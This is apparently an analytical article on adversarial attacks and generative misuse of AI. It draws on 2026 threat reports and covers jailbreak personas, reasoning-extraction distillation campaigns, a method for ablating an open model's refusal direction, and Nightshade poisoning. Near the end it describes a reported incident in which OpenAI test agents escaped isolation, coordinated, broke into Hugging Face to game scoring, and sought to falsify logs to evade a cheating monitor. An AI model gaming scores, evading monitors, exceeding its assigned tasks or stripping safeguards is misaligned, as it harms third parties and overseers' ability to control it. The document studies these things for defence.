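Circuit Breakers is harder to classify as adversarial training. Nasr and colleagues group it with methods that train on attacks, while Simko and colleagues describe its training set as about 5,000 pairs of harmful requests and replies. If nobody has disguised the requests, the method is closer to refusal training applied to the model's representations. Latent adversarial training does count, because the developer computes an attack on the hidden layers and updates the model to withstand it.

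GPT-Red has been used for both red teaming and adversarial training. In one red-teaming test, Wallace and colleagues used it to attack an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, and it got the agent to cut a price to $0.50 and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI reported the weaknesses and began testing new safeguards, which may only be extra checks on who is giving the agent orders. This would become adversarial training if OpenAI used those attacks to update the model behind the agent.

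## Generative misuse: harmful use of a model that works as built

Adversarial training protects a model from people who try to make it behave in ways its developer didn't intend, but many harmful uses don't require unintended behavior. In one fraud recorded by Marchal and colleagues, a finance worker sent $25 million to criminals who had used generative AI to impersonate several coworkers on a video call. The criminals were able to deceive the worker because the software was good at producing realistic video of real people.

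### Two definitions of misuse

Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy of attackers' goals includes misuse enablement, which means circumventing an owner's technical restrictions. Their index of attacks on generative systems lists only prompt injection under "misuse violations", and also lists it under availability, integrity and privacy.

Marchal and colleagues define misuse as the deliberate use of generative AI tools for actions that may cause harm, "as well as attacks on generative AI systems themselves". They exclude accidents and malfunctions, such as a chatbot inventing a fact.

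Vassilev and colleagues treat enabling misuse as one kind of attack on a model, while Marchal and colleagues treat attacking a model as one kind of misuse. The table shows how both groups classify five cases and whether each case is generative misuse, which here means the deliberate harmful use of a generative model's capabilities.

| Case | Vassilev and colleagues | Marchal and colleagues | Generative misuse? |
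|---|---|---|---|
| A fraudster clones a manager's voice with an ordinary voice tool | Not an attack on a model | Misuse | Yes |
| A thief jailbreaks a chatbot to get malware, then uses it | Misuse enablement | Misuse | Yes |
| A researcher extracts training data to expose a flaw | Privacy attack | Misuse | No |
| An artist poisons training data with Nightshade | Poisoning attack | Misuse | No |
| A chatbot invents an accusation that nobody asked for | Not an attack on a model | Not misuse | No |

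Each definition suits its purpose. Vassilev and colleagues advise people who have to secure an AI system, and the fraudster with the voice tool hasn't broken into anything. Marchal and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and two other parts of Google, wanted to know how people abuse generative AI in practice. A definition that left out the fraudster would have been of little use to them. But their definition oddly counts a researcher who reports a flaw to the developer as a case of misuse.

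The voice-cloning fraudster and the thief both commit generative misuse, but only the thief manipulates a model. The fraudster's misuse falls into a narrower core category that Marchal and colleagues call the exploitation of capabilities, in which the user asks a model for something it is built to provide and harms somebody with the result.

### What 191 reported cases involved

Marchal and colleagues collected reports of misuse published between January 2023 and March 2024. They used a commercial-style monitoring tool that gathers posts and articles from millions of sources, and also searched news sites and blogs manually. After removing duplicates and irrelevant reports, they had 191 cases. Two of the researchers independently reviewed each report to identify the tactics, then settled their disagreements.

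In nearly nine in ten cases, people exploited the systems' capabilities without attacking the systems themselves. A case could involve several tactics. The table groups the 249 uses of a tactic in the study's breakdown by goal.

| What people did | Uses of a tactic | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Depicted real or invented people | 137 | Fake calls from President Biden, networks of fake accounts, sexual images made without consent |
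| Faked or copied documents, events and works | 43 | Images of an explosion at the Pentagon that never happened |
| Produced or targeted content in bulk | 39 | Mass-produced articles and books, tailored phishing emails |
| Attacked a generative system | 30 | Prompt injection, jailbreaking, poisoning |

Researchers carried out 28 of the 30 attacks, including all 11 prompt injections and all four jailbreaks, to demonstrate or look for weaknesses. The two real-world attacks were Nightshade and FreedomGPT, a chatbot that offered users uncensored answers. Neither was an attempt to steal from anyone. If research is left out, 210 of the 212 uses of a tactic, or 99%, exploited a model's capabilities.

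The most common goal was to influence public opinion, at 27%, followed by making money from products and services at 21% and fraud at 18%. Most of the misuse took little technical skill. Many of the tactics, such as forgery and false identities, are much older than generative AI, but it made them cheaper and available to more people.

Some of the cases probably didn't break the toolmakers' rules. Two activist groups used AI to recreate the voices of people killed in school shootings, to press the US Congress to act on gun violence. Consultants for a Philadelphia sheriff filled her campaign website with invented good news. Marchal and colleagues consider uses like these a new, lower-level form of misuse, which is often neither openly malicious nor against a tool's terms of service. People will disagree about whether recreating the voices was misuse, so the boundary of the category depends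 partly on ethics.

The study has several limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. Journalists prefer sensational stories, so they are more likely to report on a faked politician than on a hacker who uses a chatbot to disguise malicious code. Companies may also keep attacks on their systems private, so the number of real-world attacks could be higher than two. The researchers often had to make an educated guess about people's motives. Their search terms included "deepfake", which may have raised the share of cases about faked people.

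Marchal and colleagues counted only what the reports described, so the figure of nearly nine in ten may also include cases in which someone bypassed a safeguard without the journalist knowing. A news story about a fake nude image, for example, seldom explains how its maker got the image. Most mainstream tools forbid such images, so the maker may have used a jailbreak, an open model or an app built for the purpose.

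### Misuse in the 2026 threat reports

The companies that run the models can see more than journalists can, because they have records of what users typed. Google and Anthropic publish some of what they find, mainly about hackers and propagandists.

In February 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that state-backed groups from North Korea, Iran, China and Russia used Gemini to write code, translate text and do research, much as other professionals do. An Iranian group gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona that would get the target to respond. A group probably linked to China gave Gemini the instructions for open-source tools and asked it to explain them. In May Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that malicious users' most common use of language models "mirrors that of standard users", namely research and troubleshooting.

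The May report also described more serious uses. The analysts found criminals with a working exploit for a previously unknown flaw, which the analysts believed AI had helped find. It was the first such case they had found. The flaw let someone who already had a password get past the second login step of a popular administration tool. The analysts did not think the criminals had used Gemini, but the code contained an invented severity score and the tidy explanations typical of a language model.

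Later reports describe models that carry out attacks as well as advising on them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the hacking cases, Claude ran commands or coordinated other agents. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, had agents test its malware against security products and rewrite any that was detected until it passed. The group was trying to evade the security products, not Claude, which it used as a tool.

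According to Mancini's news story *Google* (The Hill, 2026), Google's analysts reported in November that attackers now use autonomous systems to scan software updates, work out which flaw each update fixes, and build an attack on computers that have not installed it. Google says this happens without human involvement, but the stage of automation it says attackers have reached still includes at least one human operator, so people are probably still involved. Google also has a commercial interest in the subject, and its *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) promotes its security product alongside the findings.

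Google and Anthropic both found that the methods were mostly familiar. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, said in the company's statement that attackers were exploiting unfixed problems faster and on a larger scale, rather than using groundbreaking methods. Anthropic found stolen passwords, phishing and unpatched devices in its cases, though some of the groups also used AI to find new flaws. The main change is how much one person can do. A single French-speaking activist got into at least 14 of 42 targets linked to European politics, and built a search engine that looked up a political movement's supporters by name.

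Producing a lot of material does not guarantee much effect. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency that had used Claude to write and rewrite political stories. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but most of the articles Anthropic identified attracted little visible interest from real readers.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed a larger sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About 67% had used Claude to develop malware and 65% to disguise files or code. Only 6.5% had used it to get from one machine to others inside a victim's network (lateral movement). The share of accounts that the researchers rated medium risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They attribute this to more users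 asking for help inside networks they had already entered, but acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

### How often users had to bypass a safeguard

None of these reports gives the share of harmful requests that needed a jailbreak or another trick. Individual cases vary widely. The last case in the table comes from Anthropic, and the others come from Google Threat Intelligence Group's February and May reports.

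| User | Request | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| North Korean hackers who pose as recruiters | Job roles and salaries at security and defence companies | Gemini supplied research, with no bypass reported |
| Makers of the malware HONESTCUE | Code that downloads a file and runs it | The malware used Gemini's code, and the prompt looked harmless |
| Makers of the malware PROMPTSPY | Where to tap on a phone's screen | The prompt included a harmless persona, to get past safety filters |
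| Chinese group APT31 | Analysis of security tests on US targets | The group claimed to be trying out a testing tool |
| Chinese group UNC795 | Help with code and research, and some forbidden tools | Gemini refused to make the forbidden tools |
| Russian-speaking propagandist in the Central African Republic | Radio scripts and staff contracts, and the names of people to accuse of being militants | Claude refused to name people, and the user attributed the claims to anonymous sources |

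Google's analysts say the HONESTCUE prompt was "not malicious in its own right". Many ordinary installers download a file and run it, and only someone who knew the request came from malware would have had a reason to refuse. PROMPTSPY's makers included a persona to get past the filters, but they may not have needed one, because locating a button is such an ordinary task.

The propagandist's case shows why counting bypasses is difficult even with full records. Claude refused one request, and the user settled for something less specific. In another exchange, Claude pointed out the political bias in a scheme for scoring the radio station's staff, and the user described the same criteria in neutral terms and kept using the scheme. Changing the wording to hide the purpose is a bypass, unlike settling for a milder request, and a user may do both within minutes.

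General statements in the reports can also be read too broadly. The February report says that Google saw no direct attacks on leading models by state-backed groups during 2025, yet it describes APT31's false story. In May the analysts called that kind of story a jailbreak. They also wrote that attackers had found no breakthrough method for defeating the core security of leading models, which does not rule out many small successes.

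These cases cannot show how common any kind of misuse is. Anthropic writes that its September cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones it has found. Guru and colleagues chose accounts for which they had enough detail to classify the techniques. Both samples also leave out everyone the company failed to catch. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists detection tools, the enforcement team, intelligence partners and public information as the sources of its cases.

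Misuse that looks ordinary is probably harder to detect than misuse that bypasses safeguards, so a provider's records could considerably overstate how often misuse involves a bypass. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 harmful requests need no bypass and 100 do. If the provider detects 5% of the ordinary-looking requests and 50% of the bypass attempts, it finds 45 ordinary-looking requests and 50 bypass attempts. Bypass attempts would then make up more than half of the recorded cases, although they are only 10% of all the harmful requests.

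The sources' subjects differ for similar reasons. In the data of Marchal and colleagues, cyberattacks were the goal of only three of the 249 uses of a tactic, while hacking takes up much of the companies' reports. Hackers' use of AI may have grown since 2024, but journalists would seldom have seen it anyway, whereas threat analysts look for it. The sources agree that people often misuse models without any sophisticated attack on them, but they do not support a precise percentage.

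### Why a perfectly robust model can still be misused

The argument that adversarial training cannot end misuse has three steps:

1. Adversarial training makes a model keep to its intended policy when somebody tries to trick it.
2. Many harmful uses rely on requests that the policy permits.
3. So even a model that nobody can trick will help with those uses.

The policy here is the developer's decision about which requests the model should answer. Write P(x) for that decision on a plainly worded request x, and M for what the model does. A model is perfectly robust if no disguise d changes the outcome:

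$$M(d(x))=P(x)\quad\text{for every request } x \text{ and every disguise } d$$

This guarantees a refusal if P(x) is "refuse", however the user words the request, and an answer if P(x) is "answer", even if the user is a criminal. The formula does not include the user's purpose. A North Korean hacker and a genuine recruiter can send the same question about salaries, and a model that receives only the question can't treat them differently except by chance.

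In the hypothetical set of 1,000 requests, suppose that half of the 100 bypass attempts succeed. The model then answers 950 harmful requests. Adversarial training that lowers the bypass success rate to 5% reduces the total to 905, and perfect robustness reduces it to 900. The training cuts successful jailbreaks by 90% but harmful answers by only about 5%. But if any of the 100 forbidden requests ask how to make a biological weapon, blocking those 100 may matter more than blocking the other 900.

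In its ideal form, adversarial training only enforces a policy. In practice, it may also cause over-refusal, which can accidentally stop some harmful requests that the policy permits. A developer can also train the model to refuse certain ordinary-looking requests. This might reduce misuse, but it does so by changing the policy.

Robustness can also help a criminal. An agent that ignores instructions planted in a web page is safer for an honest user, but if a criminal uses the same agent to break into a company's systems, it will also ignore instructions the company has planted to stop it.

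Individual cases, including the recruiter research and the HONESTCUE prompts, give good support to the claim that many harmful requests look permitted. But most of the accounts that Guru and colleagues studied had used Claude to develop malware, which is hard to mistake for office work. Anthropic had already caught these accounts and could describe them in detail, so they probably included more obvious cases than a random sample of misuse would. Even malware development can involve harmless-looking pieces. Google's analysts found that one Russia-linked program contained 32 separate checks of the computer's daylight saving status. A language model apparently wrote these checks, and their only purpose was to make the program look innocent.

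### Stricter policies

A developer could respond to misuse by forbidding more uses. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic's most capable models now automatically block requests for tasks such as ransomware development and mass data theft. Security professionals have to go through a verification programme to use the models for riskier work that both attackers and defenders do, which any customer could once request.

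Stricter rules make adversarial training more valuable. Suppose the developer in the example forbids 300 more of the 1,000 harmful requests, and everyone who is refused tries a bypass.

| Policy | Permitted harmful requests | Forbidden harmful requests | Answered if 50% of bypasses succeed | Answered if 5% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 900 | 100 | 950 | 905 |
| Stricter | 600 | 400 | 800 | 620 |

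Better robustness prevents 45 harmful answers under the original policy and 180 under the stricter one. The new rules also prevent fewer harmful answers without better robustness, because many users get around them. Adversarial training can therefore help against misuse, but only by making it harder to get around restrictions that a developer has chosen to make.

The difficulty is that honest people make the same requests. Let h be the share of people sending a particular request who intend harm, H the average harm that a refusal prevents when the sender is one of them, and B the average benefit that an honest sender loses. Refusing everyone does more good than harm only if

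$$hH>(1-h)B$$

If one sender in 1,000 intends harm, H has to be more than 999 times B. This may well be true of detailed help with a dangerous virus, but is unlikely for translating a business email. H is also small when the user can easily get the same help elsewhere, such as from an open model on their own computer. Marchal and colleagues point out that misuse often depends on qualities that developers are working to improve, such as realistic images. Removing those qualities would make the product worse for everyone.

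Stricter rules are also hard to write when people disagree about whether a use is harmful. A developer could ban imitating dead people's voices, but that would stop families who want to hear a relative again as well as campaigners who never asked for consent.

### Judging intent from context

A developer could instead keep a request available and try to work out why a particular person is making it. The policy then depends on the context c as well as the request x, so P(x) becomes P(x, c). This weakens the argument considerably, because two people who send the same words may have very different histories. Someone who asks for an explanation of a login system may be a student, but that is less likely if the same account has just asked how to hide a program from antivirus software.

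Small clues can add up quickly. Suppose one account in 10,000 is malicious, and a certain kind of request is ten times as common among malicious accounts as among honest ones. After one such request, the chance that the account is malicious is only about 0.1%. After four different clues of the same strength, it is about 50%, provided the clues are independent. That would justify human review, although half of the accounts flagged this way would belong to honest users.

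Companies already use this kind of evidence. Guru and colleagues scored each account's risk from signs of the user's intentions and skill, the help the model gave, and the actual or possible damage. Anthropic says it can sometimes spot an influence operation before anything reaches a social network, while the organisers are still planning it and inventing people to post the material. Google's analysts watched one group use Gemini to look for email addresses and, soon afterwards, send phishing messages to the same accounts. The searches might have seemed innocent without evidence of the phishing, which took place outside the conversation.

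But users can hide or invent context. Google reported in November 2025 that some attackers posed as students to get past safeguards. Others divide their activity among many accounts. The May report describes tools that register accounts automatically and services that pool them. In the example above, if a user spreads the four suspicious requests over four accounts, each account has a 0.1% chance of being malicious.

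Stolen access makes an account's history misleading. The activist who targeted European parties used other people's API keys, the codes that programs use to reach a model, for a month and mixed the activity with the owners' own. SecurityBrief reports a related case from Google's September findings. An intruder got into a victim's cloud account, switched on its AI services and tried to obtain more graphics hardware to run them, which would have looked to the provider like a known customer using more AI.

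When a policy depends on context, such as who is asking, an attacker can defeat it with a false identity or a borrowed account without changing the harmful request. Adversarial training could teach a model to give less weight to unsupported claims about who is asking, but honest students and security testers make such claims too. Better evidence of identity, which has to come from outside the prompt, would help the developer distinguish them from attackers.

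## Cases that fall between the categories

The four sorting questions from the beginning give a different set of answers for each of the main concepts.

| Concept | Who acts, against whom | What changes | Must the model depart from its owner's intention? | Who suffers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | An attacker, against the owner or users of a deployed model | An input | Yes | People who rely on the output |
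| Poisoning | An attacker, against whoever trains or later uses the model | The training data or parameters | Yes | The model's owner and users |
| Learned attack | Anyone who trains an attacker, including the target's owner | The attacker's own system, and through it the target's inputs | Yes | Nobody in an authorised test, otherwise as for evasion |
| Adversarial training | The owner, against future attackers | The defended model's parameters | No | Nobody directly |
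| Generative misuse | A user, against other people | Often nothing | No, though it may | Usually someone outside the conversation |

People often do two of these things at once. A case is also hard to classify when it is unclear who owns the model, who gave consent or what the user wanted.

### The false security auditor

In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group said that a hacking group it calls UNC2814 had written the prompts telling Gemini it was a senior security auditor or an expert on C and C++ programs. In one false story, the user had extracted the files of a device such as a router and was checking it for flaws that would let someone run commands on it without logging in. The group's targets included software in TP-Link devices.

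Google's analysts put this case under the heading "AI as a Tool", which suggests misuse. But they also call the prompt a jailbreak, which suggests an attack on the model.

It could be called an attack because the group put a false story into the input to get answers that Gemini's safeguards might have withheld. It is unclear whether the story was necessary, because Google does not say how Gemini responds to the same request without it, and people often give a model an expert role just to get better answers. The same report describes hackers testing a plug-in that supplies a model with knowledge from more than 85,000 real security flaws. Like the story, the plug-in changes the model's input, but its purpose is to make the model better at finding flaws.

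Google could find out whether the story worked as a jailbreak by sending Gemini the request many times, both with the story and without it. The story would be a jailbreak if Gemini refused the plain request nine times in ten but answered the disguised one eight times in ten, and it would have no effect if Gemini answered both equally often.

Gemini can find flaws in software, and the group wanted those flaws for break-ins, so this was misuse whether or not Gemini would have refused the plain request. If it would have refused, this was also an attack. Both labels can apply because "attack" describes what the group did to the model, and "misuse" describes what the group wanted the answers for.

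The case is less clear if Google's policy allows Gemini to help genuine auditors. Gemini then did what Google intended, given what it had been told, just as a bank clerk can follow the rules and still hand money to someone with a forged passport. The story may also be partly true. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that a criminal who had broken into several companies claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two of the companies they had extorted. If so, that person could have truthfully told a model that they found flaws for a living and that companies paid them for it.

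Sometimes it is unclear whether a use of generative AI is misuse at all. Anthropic also describes a researcher who used Claude to build a catalogue of animal venoms, with the stated aim of developing painkillers and antidepressants. The same catalogue could help someone design a paralysing toxin. Anthropic concluded that it could not reliably identify a user's intent in such highly technical work. It banned the account for using Claude from a region where the company doesn't offer it, a violation it could establish without knowing the purpose of the research.

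### Deepfakes and wigs against face recognition

If UNC2814's activity was both an attack and misuse, it involved a single model. A fraudster who uses a deepfake to get past an identity check misuses the model that generates the deepfake and attacks a second model, the one that checks identity.

ID.me verifies people's identities by comparing a selfie with the photograph on an official document. Some of the more than 80,000 attempts to fool it in late 2020 used deepfakes, but the figure doesn't show how many did or how many attempts succeeded.

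The sorting questions apply to each model separately. The fraudster misused the image generator but did not attack it, because producing a realistic face is what its owner built it to do. Showing that face to the identity service to make it accept the wrong person was evasion. The same picture is therefore an ordinary output of the generator and an adversarial input to the identity service's model. Neither company sees the whole fraud, because the generator's owner sees only a request for a face, and the identity service sees the face without knowing how it was made.

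If the fraudster submits a good deepfake of Ana, the face-recognition model correctly matches the face to her passport photograph. The model has made a mistake only if it was also supposed to determine whether Ana was in front of the camera. Identity services often have a separate check for signs of a live person, which the deepfake would also have to pass.

The case of the New Jersey man accused of the $2.5 million unemployment fraud is even harder to call evasion. He allegedly put photographs of himself in wigs on fake driving licences that carried other people's details, then wore the matching wig for each selfie. The face-recognition model correctly matched two pictures of the same man, so even a perfectly accurate model would have let him through. He evaded the identity system as a whole because it accepted the fake licences as genuine.

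Most deepfake tools are designed to convince people rather than to fool a particular identity verification service. If a fraudster trained a generator to produce faces that a copy of the service accepted, that would be adversarial attack learning as well as misuse of generative AI.

### Copying a model by asking it questions

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, and Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls it a legitimate method. The dispute is about companies that distil a rival's model without permission.

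In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it wrote to two US senators about a campaign by operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. The Standard reports that this campaign produced more than 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks, through almost 25,000 accounts. By September Anthropic had found more campaigns, by seven Chinese laboratories in all, and published totals for five of them. The daily averages in the table are calculated from those totals, assuming that "between May and July" covers all three months.

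| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Google has reported the same practice on a smaller scale. In February, its Threat Intelligence Group described a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, apparently to reproduce Gemini's reasoning ability in languages other than English.

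Both companies call this an attack, and it fits the definition of model extraction, since the distiller recovers a model's behaviour by querying it. But Google's analysts say that distillers use "legitimate API access", meaning the ordinary connection that paying customers use. Each answer may be the same one the provider would have given any other customer. On the third sorting question, simple distillation therefore looks more like misuse than an attack, because the teacher model can behave as its owner intended throughout.

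In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, objects to the term "distillation attack". He argues that distillation is standard practice across the industry and that the term will make a useful technique sound criminal. When a lawyer asked Elon Musk in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models, Musk answered "Partly". Lambert wants companies to stop the trickery that some Chinese laboratories use, but he would call it jailbreaking or abuse.

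He also points out that it can be hard to say which models a developer has distilled. A developer might use GPT to write training examples for a small model that converts PDFs to text, use the small model to produce a large amount of clean text, and train a third model on that text. The third model learned indirectly from GPT, but few people would call it a copy of GPT.

A related objection is that copying answers is not theft. Sokhansanj's *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (2026) argues that distillers never obtain the model's parameters or source code and generally receive the same kind of output as any legitimate customer. He allowed that the case would be different if distillers could get information like the model's full private reasoning, but wrote in July that there was no evidence of this.

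Anthropic published such evidence two months later. It normally withholds Claude's full reasoning from customers. According to Anthropic, Alibaba added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning before the answer. Another laboratory tested more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting the reasoning. Most failed, but the laboratory then used the successful ones in a larger campaign. The testing was a search for a jailbreak, and a request succeeded if the hidden reasoning appeared in the output.

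Anthropic's cases combine three acts. Opening accounts with false names and stolen cards is ordinary fraud. Tricking Claude into revealing its reasoning is an attack on the model under every definition used here. Training a student model on ordinary answers is extraction if the provider has forbidden it but routine product development if the provider agrees, just as consent distinguishes a red team from a criminal.

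It is less clear whether unauthorised distillation is also generative misuse, because that depends on who is harmed. The provider may lose customers, but ordinary competition can have the same effect. Google's analysts say that distillation typically poses no risk to ordinary users. Anthropic argues that it can endanger the public, because the distilled model does not inherit the original model's safeguards. In Anthropic's own research, a distilled model could help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even if the copied exchanges contained little about those subjects. Anthropic gives no measurements, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

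Anthropic says that Moonshot sent almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days without telling the customers, and showed them Claude's answers as if they came from its own model, Kimi. The requests included working passwords and company code, so forwarding them harmed the customers' privacy whether or not Moonshot trained a model on the answers.

How much the laboratories gained is also disputed. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert judged the effect of the campaigns reported in February to be "very mixed". Sokhansanj noted that DeepSeek, one of China's strongest developers, accounted for only 150,000 of the exchanges reported then, which suggested that it did not need much distillation. The later figure of 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks weakens that argument, although the number of exchanges doesn't show how much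 DeepSeek's models improved.

All of these counts come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, who accuses Anthropic of trying to hold back Chinese competitors. Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic later named as one of the seven laboratories. Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's request for comment.

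### Removing the safeguards from an open model

A distilled model may lack the teacher's safeguards because nobody copied them. With an open model, anyone can download the parameters and remove the safeguards.

One method is to fine-tune the model on harmful requests paired with helpful answers, which is refusal training in reverse. Another method edits the model's internal representations of the text. The person making the change runs the model on requests it refuses and on requests it answers, takes the average representation of each group, and subtracts the second average from the first. The result, scaled to a length of 1, is a direction r that tends to distinguish refusals from answers. They then remove that direction from every representation h:

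$$h' = h-(h\cdot r)\,r$$

If h is (3, 4) and r is (1, 0), then h′ is (0, 4). If the model's refusals depend mostly on the direction r, it will rarely refuse but will keep most of its other abilities. The change can be built into the parameters, so later users don't need a jailbreak.

There is a good case for calling this an attack. It circumvents restrictions the developer set on purpose, so it fits what Vassilev and colleagues call misuse enablement. Marchal and colleagues also counted FreedomGPT, a chatbot that offered uncensored answers, among attacks on generative systems.

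The case against is that the person has changed only their own copy, and the developer's copy and everybody else's still refuse. The licence may allow modifications, and the developer knew when publishing the parameters that people could make them. People can also have reasons for the change that harm no one, such as a malware analyst who wants a model that doesn't refuse to discuss malware, or a safety researcher who wants to measure what the model could do without its refusals.

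The developer and the person who downloaded the model can both reasonably claim to be its owner, so there is no single answer to whether the edited model works as its owner intended. It works as the downloader intended but departs from the developer's intention.

It is therefore better to treat removing the safeguards and using the edited model as separate acts. The removal enables misuse, but generative misuse occurs only when somebody uses the model to do harm. Many harmful uses do not require removing safeguards. For example, the Russian state-backed group whose malware prompted Qwen2.5-Coder for Windows commands did not need to remove any, because the commands were ordinary.

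The removal resembles poisoning, because both change a model's parameters so that it behaves badly by the developer's standards. But a poisoner harms someone who relies on the model without knowing about the change, while someone who edits a model for their own use deceives nobody. It would be poisoning if they uploaded the edited version under the original name and a school installed it as a homework helper.

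Buyers in the criminal market can be deceived as well. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that Xanthorox, a service marketed to criminals as an independent AI model, relied on jailbroken commercial models. Customers who thought they were buying a model without safeguards were paying for jailbreaks that the commercial providers could block.

### Nightshade

Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) designed Nightshade to corrupt what an image generator learns about a particular word. It reverses the usual roles, because the attackers are artists and the targets are companies that train image generators on the artists' work without permission.

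Suppose an artist wants a model to confuse dogs with cats. The tool takes a picture of a dog, x, and a picture of a cat, x_c, and looks for a small change δ to the dog picture:

$$\min_\delta\; D\big(F(x+\delta),\,F(x_c)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|\le p$$

F is the part of an image generator that turns a picture into a list of features, D measures the distance between two such lists, and p limits the visible change. The altered picture still looks like a dog to a person, and its caption still contains the word "dog", but a model that trains on it receives the features of a cat with that word. After enough such examples, the model draws something like a cat when a user asks for a dog.

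Earlier poisoning attacks typically needed poisoned data to make up nearly 20% of the training set, which no artist could achieve in a collection of billions of pictures. Shan and colleagues needed fewer than 100 poisoned pictures to corrupt a model's response to a prompt. That was enough because only a small part of a huge collection relates to any one word, and an artist targeting that word has to outweigh only that part.

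Nightshade is clearly a poisoning attack, but its mathematics is close to that of an evasion attack. The target is the features of a chosen picture instead of a wrong label.

Whether the artist does anything wrong is a separate question. Shan and colleagues propose poisoning to deter companies that ignore artists' requests not to collect their pictures. The artist publishes an altered version of their own work without breaking into any system, and the company itself collects the altered picture for training. A company that asks permission can get an unaltered copy.

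The strongest argument against Nightshade is that the artist cannot control whom it harms. If somebody reposts the picture on a page without an opt-out request, a university group that honours such requests could still collect it. The damage also spreads to words related to the targeted one, so people who use the finished model for innocent purposes get worse pictures. A person can accept these objections, which are about fairness and care, and still think that artists are entitled to protect their work.

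People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days. *Light in the darkness* (Research in Germany, 2025) reports more than 8.8 million combined downloads of Nightshade and Glaze, a related tool that hides an artist's style from AI models. Downloads don't show how many poisoned pictures are online or whether any commercial model has learned from them.

As a deterrent, Nightshade works only if it makes unauthorised collection more expensive than a licence. Let f be the price of a licence per picture, q the share of collected pictures that are poisoned, and c what each poisoned picture costs the company, in damage or in cleaning up. Collecting without permission is the more expensive choice if

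$$qc>f$$

If a licence costs $1 per picture and one picture in 20 is poisoned, each poisoned picture has to cost the company more than $20 for licensing to be cheaper. Automatically finding and cleaning poisoned pictures would cost far less.

According to the University of Cambridge, a tool called LightShed detected Nightshade-protected pictures with 99.98% accuracy and removed the protection from them. Detection alone might suit the artists, because a company that discarded every protected picture it found would be leaving their work out of its training data, as they had asked. Removing the protection defeats Nightshade, because the company can then train on the cleaned picture.

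A company may not need a specialised tool to strip the protection from pictures. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) describes how general image models can do this in response to a simple text prompt, a method that worked in eight case studies covering six protection schemes. An image model that cleans up a noisy picture is working as built, so a company that uses one to get around an artist's wishes is arguably misusing generative AI, while the artist is the one attacking a model.

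Researchers use "adversary" for opposite sides, depending on whether they are trying to protect the model or the picture. For Shan and colleagues, the attacker is the person who poisons the picture, while in the paper on image-to-image models, the adversary is the person who removes the protection.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the agents escaped OpenAI's control. The most detailed outside account of what they did is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems.

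OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them managed to exchange messages. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and looked for another way to get a passing score. About 700 later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. METR's investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked. Agents took part even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

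The agents departed from what their owner intended, as a model under attack does. But no outsider had altered their inputs, poisoned their training data or tricked them with a prompt. Nobody misused them either, because OpenAI had asked them to attack practice targets and did not intend to harm Hugging Face. Misuse has to be deliberate, so the test would not count as misuse even if it was careless.

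One part of the incident resembles adversarial machine learning. The agents believed that another model would read the records of their work to check for cheating, so they looked for ways to falsify those records. If such a model had been checking, this would have been an attempt at evasion, with AI agents as the attackers. METR understands that OpenAI had not set up that check.

To Hugging Face, the break-in was an ordinary computer intrusion, except that no person had decided to carry it out. METR calls such events misalignment incidents, in which an AI system pursues something its developer did not want. Adversarial machine learning and generative misuse both require a person or group with a hostile or harmful purpose, and this case involved none.

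## What the distinctions change in defence, testing and law

Suppose a company provides the email assistant that Ana's firm uses. One attacker publishes poisoned web pages, hoping the company will train on them, and another plants instructions in an email to Ana. A rival sends the assistant millions of questions to copy it, while a fraudster with an ordinary account uses it to write phishing emails. The company has to deal with all four, and the best control for one often does little to stop the others.

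### Matching controls to threats

| Threat | Controls that help | Why they do little against other threats |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Records of where training data came from, checksums, data filters | Planted emails, copying and fraud all happen after training |
| Prompt injection | Adversarial training, limited permissions | A fraudster wants only text, which the assistant is built to write |
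| Model extraction | Rate limits, less detailed answers | A planted email may need only one reading, and a fraudster only a few answers |
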